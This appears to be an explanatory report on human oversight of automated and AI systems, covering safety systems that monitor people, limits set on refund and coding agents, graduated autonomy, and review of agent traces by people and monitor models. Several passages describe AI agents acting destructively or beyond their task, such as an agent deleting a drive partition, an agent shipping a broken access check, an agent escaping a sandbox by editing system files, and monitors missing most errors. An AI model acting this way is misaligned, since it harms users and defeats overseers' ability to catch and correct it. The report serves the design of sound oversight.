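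Communication changed more than the results did. People with an AI partner sent 56 percent more messages than those with a human partner, and more of these were about the task and fewer were social. They edited the text far less and left 58 percent of the writing to their partner, compared with 50 percent in human pairs. Of those with an AI partner, 94.5 percent realised it was an AI. Only 57 percent of those with a human partner identified it as human, so some people in human pairs probably thought they were talking to a machine.

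One of these experiments lasted a day and the other 40 minutes, so they can't show how a person and a system adapt to each other over months. Few studies can show this. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, only 11 observed more than one session, and only seven had both the person and the system adapting.

### Is an AI system a teammate?

Fortune (2025) reported the Procter & Gamble experiment as evidence that AI is "becoming a genuine teammate". Some researchers also call AI a teammate, while others think the term does harm.

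Johnson and colleagues make a practical argument from interdependence. They note that engineers already plan for robots to work beside people, and argue that making a robot a teammate requires designing for interdependence as well as giving it what it needs to work autonomously. Engineers must therefore ask what information the robot should share with its partner and when. Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue from AI's effects. They find that AI provides some of each benefit for which organisations form teams, namely better results, shared expertise and motivation.

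The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is a prominent critic of calling AI systems "teammates", a word that suggests two parties of similar standing. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that people, not computers, are responsible for what computers do, and that designers should build powerful tools that people control. If a shop's returns page promises a refund that the shop can't afford, the customer will hold the shop to it, and the manager will want to know who let the page go online. It isn't enough to say the team did when one member is an AI system that can't be reliably questioned about its reasons or lose its job.

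One reply is that teams don't need equal members. A surgical team has a surgeon in charge, and Johnson and colleagues say that the partners' abilities need not match. Directability also requires that the person can command the machine. This reply answers the objection about control fairly well, but not the one about responsibility, because a junior nurse who takes orders is still responsible for mistakes.

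*Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) applies a stricter test to AI agents, the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared cooperative activity. It requires the parties to respond to each other, support each other and be committed to the joint activity. Agents like those in Magentic-UI and Cocoa respond and give support to some degree. Whether software can be committed to anything is a question about minds, and people shouldn't have to answer it before deciding who checks which parts of the work.

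In Ju and Aral's study, people in human pairs who sent a larger share of social messages produced more ads. Among people paired with an AI agent, those who kept to the task produced more and better ads. The researchers did not assign conversation styles, so weaker workers may simply have chatted more. But if conversation style did affect the results, treating an AI agent like a colleague is poor advice, even when it does a colleague's work.

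The interdependence argument supports its three requirements better than it supports the word, because a designer can meet all three in something called a tool. A company can specify directly what the word leaves out: who may change the work, who may stop it and who releases it. In Ju and Aral's experiment, the agent could edit everything but only people could submit, so it was clear who controlled release. The shop could adopt the same rule for its returns page, but a clerk who submitted the page unread would be in much the same position as the doctors at Cigna.

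## AI systems that monitor and correct people

Some systems reverse the usual roles, so that a person does the work and the system watches for mistakes. Suppose the shop has the clerk decide every refund again and uses an AI system to monitor the clerk. The system could do three quite different things:

- *Warn.* A message appears when the clerk is about to refund the same kettle twice. The clerk can ignore it.
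- *Block or take control.* The system refuses to send the second payment, whatever the clerk clicks.
- *Steer.* The system sets a target of 125 requests an hour and ranks the clerks by speed. It never touches a refund.

In decision support, advice arrives before the person decides. Here the person is already acting, and a system that warns or blocks steps in only when it detects a problem. (In the taxonomy of Singh and Szajnfarber, a system that can take control is "on" the loop and one that can only warn is "over" it.)

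Here the catch rate is the share of the person's mistakes that the system catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of their sound actions that it interrupts. Drivers, pilots and doctors are usually right, so most interruptions may be needless even if the false-alarm rate is low.

### Automatic emergency braking

A car with automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver doesn't. The largest body of evidence on the system's effects comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the American road safety regulator. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states.

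Cars with automatic braking ran into the vehicle in front 49.1 percent less often than cars without it. The reduction was 55.3 percent for crashes with a moderate or worse injury and 41.8 percent for fatal or serious ones. The reduction rose from 45.5 percent for 2015–2017 models to 51.6 percent for 2021–2023 models.

PARTS estimated how much each group of cars was on the road from how often other vehicles hit them from behind. If cars without automatic braking rear-end another vehicle 100 times for every 100 times they are rear-ended, and cars with it do so 51 times, the reduction is 49 percent. PARTS also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

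If a car brakes for no reason and the car behind runs into it, this measure counts the crash as a sign of more driving, which makes automatic braking look better than it is. PARTS cites comparisons with miles travelled in support of the measure, and needless braking is unlikely to explain a reduction of half. But the study doesn't report how often cars braked needlessly.

The other systems in the study had much smaller effects:

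| System | Crashes it should prevent | Reduction, all crashes | Reduction, moderate or worse injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking | Hitting the vehicle in front | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | Hitting pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users | 8.5% (injury crashes only) | 7.9% |
| Lane-departure warning alone | Leaving the road | Not significant | Not significant |
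| Warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Leaving the road | 4.4% | 10.6% |

The lane systems allow a rough comparison between warning a driver and steering for them. Only the versions that steer had a measurable effect, but the difference is small, and warning-only systems were becoming rarer in newer models, so the groups of cars may have differed in other ways. No such comparison is possible for braking because every car with automatic braking also had a collision warning.

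PARTS recorded whether a car left the factory with a system, but not whether the system was on when the car crashed. If drivers often switch lane keeping off because it annoys them, it may work better when it is on than these figures suggest.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a task or unconscious from the force of a turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, engineers first tried six different warning systems on the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. Other pilots found the warnings came too early and ignored them or switched them off.

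The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on American F-16s in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last moment, rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the system's designers ranked three principles. The system must first do no harm, then not impede the pilot, and only then avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's whole purpose, but it comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and it can't save anyone who has done so.

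To find out how late the system should act, test pilots flew towards the ground in various conditions and pulled up at their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The engineers expressed the result as time before impact. Earlier efforts had used height above the ground, but a height that is ample in level flight may be far too low in a steep dive.

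The result was a "nuisance budget", the time within which the system has to start its recovery from a dive. It starts when pilots would no longer consider an automatic pull-up premature and ends at the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground.

Waiting also gives the system better information. A pilot who is awake and knows where the ground is will nearly always have pulled up by then, so an aircraft that is still diving probably has a pilot who needs help. In signal detection terms, the delay raises d′, and false alarms fall without a matching drop in correct detections. But waiting leaves very little margin for error in the map or the prediction.

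The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, though that count is several years old. Someone has to judge in each case that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but some cases leave little doubt. In one, a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre and came round as the system was levelling the wings. In 2026 Aviation Week reported that the US Navy would begin fitting the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

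A good safety system can also encourage risk. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more aggressively. Its display has two arrows that move toward each other as a recovery approaches. The 15 test pilots they interviewed liked the arrows because they made the system predictable, but a pilot could also use them to judge how much lower to fly.

### Prescription alerts

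Hospital software may alert a doctor who prescribes a drug that interacts badly with one the patient already takes. The doctor can then change the prescription or override the alert. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled published override rates and found that clinicians overrode 79.8 percent of interaction alerts (95 percent confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent.

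The usual explanation is alert fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* defines this as overriding more alerts and relying on quick rules of thumb instead of thinking carefully about each one. It cites a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports, and busier wards may differ in other ways. Overriding can become a habit, and clinicians may then dismiss an important alert along with the rest.

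But an override rate is as ambiguous as an approval rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and the software flags 9 of them along with 99 (10 percent) of the safe ones. A doctor who judged all 108 alerts correctly would override 92 percent of them, so a doctor who overrode only 80 percent would be changing some safe prescriptions unnecessarily.

Reviewers have had little success so far in separating good overrides from bad ones. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent. The reasons clinicians enter don't reliably show whether an override was appropriate either. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a blood-pressure alert that clinicians overrode in 59.6 percent of 1,243 cases. They most often chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", followed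 by reviewing the chart and talking to the patient. These are sensible next steps, but clinicians could also have chosen them just to close the alert quickly.

There is little evidence on whether drug interaction alerts help patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* searched for controlled studies up to the end of 2024, found eight, and describes the effect on patient outcomes as unproven.

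Hospitals can reduce alerts by dropping those for minor drug interactions or taking a patient's laboratory results into account. They can't easily copy the fighter aircraft's solution, because an alert appears before there is any sign that the doctor has missed something. A doctor who knows about the interaction and has already planned a blood test gets the same message as one who forgot about the other drug.

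### Software that manages workers

The shop's target of 125 requests an hour leaves just under 29 seconds for each. The clerk can open a customer's history, but if that takes two minutes, the clerk falls about four requests behind. After a few weeks near the bottom of the ranking, the clerk may well stop opening histories. The software would then have changed how the clerk decides refunds without warning about or blocking any of them. The speed scorecards that Cigna sent its medical directors could have worked the same way, since doctors who opened patients' files would have looked slow.

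Some employers have also used software to enforce such targets. In 2019 The Verge reported that Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year. According to a letter from Amazon's lawyer, the system tracked each worker's rate of work and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon said supervisors could override the system.

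This case is hard to evaluate with the usual rates because a target affects every decision, including those of workers who never receive a warning, unlike an emergency stop, which somebody can examine afterwards. To measure the target's effect on refunds, the shop would have to assign clerks different targets at random and compare how many mistakes they make.

A target can also weaken a person's oversight of another system. If scheduling software sets the pace at which the clerk approves an AI agent's decisions, it limits how carefully the clerk can check them. An investigator who looked only at the agent and its approval screen would miss why the clerk catches few errors.

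### Who can correct the system

| | Can the person override one intervention? | Can the person switch the system off? | Who sets its rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automatic braking** | Usually, by accelerating or steering | Often, until the next start | The carmaker, within regulations |
| **Ground-collision avoidance** | Yes, with a switch or a hard push on the stick | Yes | The armed forces and the manufacturer |
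| **Prescription alerts** | Usually, sometimes after giving a reason | Usually not | The hospital and its software supplier |
| **Management software** | Only a specific decision, such as a warning, and only if the employer allows appeals | No | The employer |

Letting people override a system can reduce the protection it gives. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* quotes an account of the F-16 tests in which the aircraft lost hundreds of feet of altitude because of a 0.3-second override. The designers therefore prevented pilots from rolling or yawing the aircraft during an automatic recovery. Pilots can still pull up harder, and they can cancel the recovery with a paddle switch or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. These controls let a pilot who knows the system is wrong cancel the recovery at once, with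 little risk that a confused pilot will cancel it by accident.

Workers have the least control, although their jobs may depend on the system. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. An EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review. The directive also forbids using such software to put undue pressure on workers. This rule comes closer to addressing the problem of targets, but undue pressure is harder to prove. The directive covers people who work through apps, such as delivery riders, so it would not help the shop's clerk.

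### Why policy on human control overlooks these systems

Policy on human control mostly starts from a definition of oversight in which people oversee AI systems, not the reverse. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* gives the common understanding of oversight as supervision of an AI system by at least one person. Mitchell and colleagues define it as the ways in which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour, and the duties they list from the EU's AI Act all concern what a person can do to a system. A rule that a human must make the decision is already satisfied when a person does the work and software monitors them, as with the clerk who has a target of 125 an hour and decides every refund.

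Researchers were also slow to describe arrangements in which AI systems monitor people. In a 2023 review, Singh and Szajnfarber found that researchers had not meaningfully distinguished arrangements beyond "in" and "on" the loop.

The AI Act classes many systems that allocate work or evaluate workers as high-risk, so its oversight duties can apply to them. But the employer assigns the overseer, and in the shop that would probably be the manager who wanted the target.

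The opposing view is that these systems are ordinary safety devices, already covered by product safety rules, and need no separate policy on human control. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) take much this approach to a version for light aircraft in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, a report for the US aviation regulator. They describe the system as a last-resort safety net and argue that regulators could certify it largely under existing guidance. To address the main questions about control, they propose that the pilot must be able to disconnect the system immediately and that its makers must keep the risk of causing a collision very low. They accept that some such risk will remain, and weigh it against the crashes that the system would prevent.

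This view is convincing for braking and ground-collision avoidance, because the system acts for a few seconds, on one kind of danger, and the driver or pilot almost always wants that danger avoided. The view is less convincing for prescription alerts, because a safety device needs a known false-alarm rate and hospitals have no agreed way to tell a false alarm from a bad override. It fails for management software, because an employer may want speed where a worker wants time to do the job properly. A product test could confirm that the shop's software counts requests correctly, but it couldn't show that 29 seconds is enough time to read a receipt.

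## Limits set before the system runs

With prior limits, a person decides before a system runs what it may do, then revises the limits based on how it behaves. A shop can restrict its AI agent this way, much as an hourly target influences a clerk's decisions in advance. Nobody has to be present when the agent acts, so prior limits work even on actions that take a fraction of a second.

Baum and Laux distinguish limits set before a system runs from ordinary design because the limits govern a live process, fit a particular deployment and remain open to revision. The last condition requires only that someone can revise the limit, so a refund cap that nobody has looked at for three years would still meet it.

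A supervisor judges individual decisions, but someone who sets limits has to judge the whole range of decisions those limits allow, most of which haven't happened yet.

### What each kind of limit can prevent

| Limit | On the refund agent | What it can prevent | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access permissions** | It can pay the card used for the purchase but can't add another card | Payments to strangers | Refunds that the customer isn't owed |
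| **Spending cap** | It can pay out £25,000 a day | Losses above the cap | Wrong payments below the cap, and every wrong refusal |
| **Isolated workspace** | It opens customers' attachments in a closed-off area without internet access | A malicious file that damages records or sends out the customer list | A bad decision that leaves the workspace in the normal way |
| **Written instructions** | "If the item is faulty, offer a replacement first" | Mistakes that no permission or number can describe | Anything the agent misreads or ignores |
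| **Play** | The manager starts a prepared plan for a faulty batch and fills in the details | Improvised handling of a known situation | Wrong details, and cases that the plan doesn't fit |

Security engineers recommend giving an agent only the access that its current task needs, a principle called least privilege. They also have to consider what permissions allow in combination. It is reasonable to let an agent change a customer's card details or pay refunds, but an agent that can do both can send money to any card, and an attacker who hijacks it can do the same.

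The choice of what to cap can matter more than the size of the cap. Suppose the agent pays 600 refunds a day, averaging £30, and one morning starts paying each of them twice. The daily cap of £25,000 stops it after about 417 refunds. By then the shop has lost £12,500, and the other 183 customers have to wait. Capping the total refunded on each order at what the customer paid for it would block the second payment of every full refund without making anyone wait.

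An isolated workspace, or sandbox, has to restrict access to both files and network connections. An agent that can't alter the shop's files but can reach the internet could still send out whatever it can read. An agent without a network connection may be able to give itself one if it can edit system files.

Software outside the language model enforces permissions, caps and isolation, whatever the model produces. Written instructions work only if the model follows them, but they are still useful because a shop can't express "be patient with bereaved customers" as a permission.

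An agent can obey all of these limits and still make a mistake. Suppose the shop sells kettles at £40 each or two for £60. A customer buys two and returns one. The kettle she keeps costs £40 on its own, so she should get £20 back, but the agent refunds the list price of £40. The money goes to the right card, the sum is below both caps and no instruction covers special offers. The manager can add a rule about offers once somebody notices, but that rule won't cover other cases nobody foresaw.

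### Plays

The idea of a play comes from team sports, where a coach calls a plan by name and trained players know what to do. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (2016) describes how an operator does the same with robots by selecting a prepared plan, adjusting its parameters and ordering the robots to carry it out. In plan approval, by contrast, the agent has usually written the plan that the person approves.

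Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions by unmanned combat aircraft. An operator might choose a play called "Airfield Denial", which the software already models as phases for flying in, attacking and flying out. The operator must add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and can then leave the rest to an automated planner or also specify the aircraft, the formation and the route. A workable plan for several aircraft can take as few as five selections. If the target is too far for the fuel on board, the planner has to report that it can't produce a plan.

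Plays are one way to delegate. Miller lists five kinds of instruction, which the shop could use as follows:

- *A goal:* "Clear the queue by six o'clock."
- *A plan:* "Check the receipt, then the order, then pay."
- *A prohibition:* "Never refund a gift card in cash."
- *A requirement:* "Open the customer's history before refusing."
- *A policy on priorities:* "Wrongly refusing a regular customer is worse than paying a day late."

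A goal allows the most freedom, because the system may pursue it by any available means. For example, an agent told to clear a queue of applications could do so by refusing everyone. Requirements are the natural remedy for wrong refusals, which caps and most permissions do not prevent.

*Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes IMPACT, a prototype US Air Force control station where operators assign tasks by calling "plays". When an operator calls a play to watch a building, the software recommends a vehicle, plans a route that accounts for no-fly zones, and warns the operator if the vehicle will arrive late. An evaluation in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) supported using IMPACT to manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending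 a base. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three earlier experiments in which people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. Participants used plays, steered the robots by hand or did both, and the flexible interface improved performance.

These results come from simulations. Plays are most likely to help in situations their designers expected, and an operator who has relied on them for months may be out of practice when no play fits.

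The military has since tried similar control in flight. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the pilot of an American F-22 fighter gave high-level directives to an unmanned YFQ-44A aircraft in October 2026. Onboard software interpreted the directives and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

In the shop, the manager could prepare a play for faulty batches. When a batch of kettles fails, the manager enters the product, the batch number and the compensation, and the agent refunds matching claims without asking for a receipt. This saves hundreds of separate judgments, but if the manager mistypes the batch number, the agent will repeat the mistake on every claim.

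### What developers do before an agent starts

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. They found four forms of work:

- *Control in advance.* Developers choose settings, list forbidden actions and write instruction files before they hand over a task.
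- *Planning together.* They draft a plan with the agent, split the task into small pieces and sometimes write the crucial lines of code themselves.
- *Monitoring.* They watch the agent's logs and can pause it, though they rarely did.
- *Review afterwards.* They read the code, test it and ask for corrections. They talked about this form the most.

Developers set limits before the agent ran because they could not predict what it would do. One said that it sometimes follows instructions and sometimes "tries to go on a tangent". They chose restrictions based on failures they had already seen or could imagine. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another called the instruction file the most important asset and constantly revised it, which is the kind of revision that Baum and Laux require.

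Correcting an agent later also took a lot of work. Developers who redirected an agent mid-task found that it often did not get back on track, and one developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. After each correction to finished code, developers had to review the code again in case the agent had changed something else.

Not everyone set limits with much care. One developer used the default settings, and another worked with an agent that a different team had configured. In such cases the user may not know the agent's limits.

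The developers also described four shortcuts, all for reviewing work afterwards:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One gave the same request to two agents and was more confident when they agreed.

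Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can examine everything an agent produces. But the shortcuts can still miss errors. In a test by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers failed to fix most of the defects in code that had passed an automatic check. Agreement between agents is also weak evidence that an answer is right, because language models can agree on a wrong one, as they often did in the debates that Wang and colleagues ran. Several of the interviewed developers said that relying on test results works only if the tests are good, and one read and approved every line of serious code.

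Seventeen interviews can show that these practices exist and why people say they adopted them, but not how common they are or how many errors they prevent, since nobody counted errors or watched the developers work. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 used agents regularly. They mostly delegated small tasks, which often took less than a minute, so they had little reason to monitor the work. The answers divide into before, during and after the agent's work partly because the interviewer asked about those stages. The finding that oversight starts before the agent does is still credible, because the developers gave specific examples.

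### Relaxing the limits as a system proves reliable

Limits that suit a new agent may be too strict for one that has worked well for a year. An international group of researchers, AI companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 recommends graduated autonomy, in which people make decisions at set points chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The organisation relaxes its approval requirements only as the agent demonstrates reliability.

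*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes typical stages in giving an agent more autonomy. In "shadow mode", the agent proposes and a person decides. Later, the agent acts by itself except at checkpoints for consequential actions, and finally it works freely within fixed permissions. The shop might start with the clerk approving every refund, then exempt refunds below £20, and later those below £100. Autonomy can also be reduced, and Amazon's cloud division proposes that systems do this automatically when they detect a security problem.

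The main objection is that a good record on routine cases is weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose an improved agent decides 3,000 requests in a row correctly. An agent that got one request in 1,000 wrong would manage this only about 5 percent of the time, so the shop can be fairly confident that the overall error rate is below one in 1,000. But if one request in 1,000 concerns a product that has injured someone, which the shop has to investigate as well as refund, the record contains only about three such requests. An agent that handled half of these wrongly would have a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right. To see 3,000 injury requests, the shop would need three million requests in total, which would take more than eight years.

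*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that an agent which succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. It suggests that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before they move an agent from a trial to real work, and higher levels for agents with more autonomy.

An agent's record on short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without error only about 36 percent of the time.

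The agent's record also depends on who checks its work. If an agent gets 50 of 1,000 requests wrong and the clerk catches 60 percent of errors, the agent will seem to get 30 wrong. If the clerk catches only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands, the agent will seem to get about seven wrong. A shop that relied on these figures would give an agent the most autonomy where its clerks caught the smallest share of errors. And once a kind of refund no longer needs the clerk's approval, the shop gets no new evidence about how well the agent handles it unless someone checks a sample.

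These problems are reasons not to relax all approvals at once based on one overall score. The shop could exempt small, routine refunds and still require a person's approval for injury claims and other rare, serious cases. It could also test the agent on 60 varied, invented injury claims instead of waiting two months for 60 real ones. If the agent handled them all correctly, an error rate above 5 percent on similar claims would be unlikely. Invented claims cover only situations somebody has thought of, so the shop should keep its caps even after dropping most approvals.

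## Review and correction after the system has acted

Review after the fact begins once an output has taken effect, whereas sign-off holds finished work until a person agrees. The clerk who audits last month's log is reviewing after the fact. This can repair a decision or improve later ones, but it can't prevent the first harm. By the time of the monthly audit, about 1,500 wrong decisions have taken effect, and even with a daily review, up to 50 would take effect first.

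Some of that harm is permanent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. One kind is an error that nobody notices before it affects later actions or other people, and another is a failure that nobody can effectively repair. Google's Antigravity agent, for example, deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and recovery largely failed. In another case, an app-building agent wrote an access check that admitted the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 apps were released with the flaw. Correcting the check doesn't undo the exposure of anything strangers have already read.

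"Review" can mean several different activities:

- *Review of one run.* Someone reads the record of a single task to find out whether the result is right.
- *Audit.* Someone examines many decisions, usually a sample, to find out how often the system goes wrong and for whom.
- *Appeal.* Someone affected by a decision asks for a new one.
- *Feedback for retraining.* A developer uses people's corrections and approvals to change the model.

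### Finding the error in one run

The record of an agent's steps is called a trace. After watching people miss errors in Magentic-UI's long traces, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote three kinds of summary by hand and tried them on 12 employees of a large technology company. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a short text with links to evidence. The third was a "specification", which listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether the agent's answers to research questions were correct:

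| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different questions, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step properly.

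Another 12 people tried the new display, which was based on the specification. Each person judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with an ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could also search the web and had about five minutes per answer. Their overall accuracy was 72.9 percent with the ordinary trace and 77.1 percent with the new display.

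The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54 percent) with either display. Accuracy differed only because they wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display. They took an average of 230 seconds to catch an error with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace, but this difference could be due to chance.

When participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary trace. The new display put a green tick beside requirements that the agent reported as met, even when the agent was wrong, which may explain the higher confidence.

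People also have trouble telling from a trace what the agent left out. One participant could not tell whether the agent had searched thoroughly, and said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong". In the shop, a trace would show that the agent opened the receipt, but the clerk would have to think of the customer's history to notice that the agent never looked at it.

### Models that look for choices the user never saw

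A second model could read the whole trace and pick out the choices that a person should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models as monitors of software work. They used three sets of 100 examples:

- *Missing requirements.* The researchers deleted 484 conditions from the documents describing 100 programs. The monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the shortened document no longer specified.
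- *Silent changes.* They made five changes to each program that contradicted its document but passed the existing tests. One such change might score answers by similar meaning instead of an exact match.
- *Decisions that users objected to.* They cut real coding sessions off just before the user complained. The monitor had to identify the decision behind the complaint, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up.

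The monitors worked either from the original material or from a version that grouped related actions and linked them to their evidence. Two other models graded most of the answers. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the eight monitors, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | Original material | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identify missing requirements | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
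| Explain silent changes | 0.13 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| Identify the decision the user objected to | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.52 |

Organising the evidence usually helped, but even the best monitors missed a lot. More access to the trace would probably not fix this. Sun and colleagues analysed the failures of three monitors on the real sessions, and in every failure the relevant events were already in the model's input.

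To measure false alarms, the researchers also tested three models on 50 sessions that contained a decision worth reporting and 50 that did not. Working from the original material, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90 percent of the first group and 88 percent of the second, a d′ of about 0.1. GLM-5.3 did best with organised evidence, flagging 54 percent of the first group and 16 percent of the second, a d′ of about 1.1. If one session in 20 contained such a decision, then in every 1,000 sessions GLM-5.3 would flag 27 of the 50 that did and 152 of the 950 that did not. About 15 percent of its flags would be correct.

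The benchmark slightly underrates the monitors, because one that named a different but equally serious decision would probably get little credit. It also doesn't test whether people act on the findings. Sun and colleagues did add a review step to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in five demonstrations based on known problems. In one, Codex without the review chose a classifier that got 90 of 120 test cases right over the original, which got 86. With the review, it discovered that some of the new training examples came from the test cases, told the user and kept the original. Codex ran each task only once with the review and once without, so the demonstrations illustrate the review step but don't measure its success rate.

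### What a sample can find

Reading single runs doesn't show how often an agent goes wrong. For that, an auditor needs a random sample. Suppose an improved refund agent gets 1 percent of decisions wrong, and the clerk checks 300 of the month's 30,000 decisions. If the clerk recognises every fault, the chance that the sample contains none is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

If 1 percent of a system's decisions are wrong, an audit of 300 randomly chosen decisions will find no errors about 5 percent of the time. An audit that finds none is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. But if the system makes 30,000 decisions a month, a rate just below 1 percent still means almost 300 wrong ones.

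Finding rarer faults requires larger samples. If one decision in 1,000 is faulty, a sample of 300 has a 74 percent chance of containing no faulty decisions. Reducing that chance to 5 percent requires a sample of roughly 3 divided by the fault rate, which here is 3,000 decisions.

But the clerk will not recognise every fault. In a test by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 39 percent of silent defects. If the clerk recognises the same share, he or she will identify only 0.39 percent of the sampled decisions as faulty. The clerk would then find no faults in a sample of 300 decisions 31 percent of the time, and would need to review about 770 to bring that chance back to 5 percent. The shop can measure the clerk's recognition rate by planting known faults in the sample, a check that Mitchell and colleagues recommend for overseers generally.

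Auditors can find more defects than the original reviewers if they have more time. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 debt cases that the Superior Court of Los Angeles had decided for the creditor, typically because the debtor never responded. Court staff have about four minutes to check each case. The auditors took 14 minutes on average, and at least three people examined each case independently. They found that 4 percent of the cases had defects that should have prevented the judgment. In 10 percent the court should have reduced the amount, and 32 percent needed corrections before judgment.

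People made these decisions without AI, but the audit would work the same way for an automated system. The audit covered only 188 cases, so a finding of 4 percent is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2 to 8 percent.

### Patterns that no single case shows

An auditor can find every sampled decision defensible and still miss unfair treatment. Suppose the refund agent refuses claims with smudged receipts more often when the customer lives in a certain district. Each refusal correctly cites a smudged receipt. An auditor who reads only refusals can't see the unfairness, because detecting it requires comparing them with similar claims the agent paid in other districts.

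To find the pattern, the shop has to compare refusal rates, which means counting all the requests from each group as well as the refusals. Suppose the agent refuses 10 percent of requests from the district and 5 percent of the rest:

| | Requests from the district | Refused | Other requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sample of 300** | 60 | 6 | 240 | 12 |
| **Whole month** | 6,000 | 600 | 24,000 | 1,200 |

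In the sample, the gap is about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Over the whole month, it is about 12 times its standard error, which chance can't plausibly explain. The shop's computer can produce the monthly figures without anybody reading the cases.

The gap still doesn't prove unfairness, because customers in the district may have bought different products or lost more receipts. The shop would next compare claims that are alike in those respects. It also needs to know which group each customer belongs to. It has addresses but probably doesn't record ethnicity or disability, and it may have good reasons not to.

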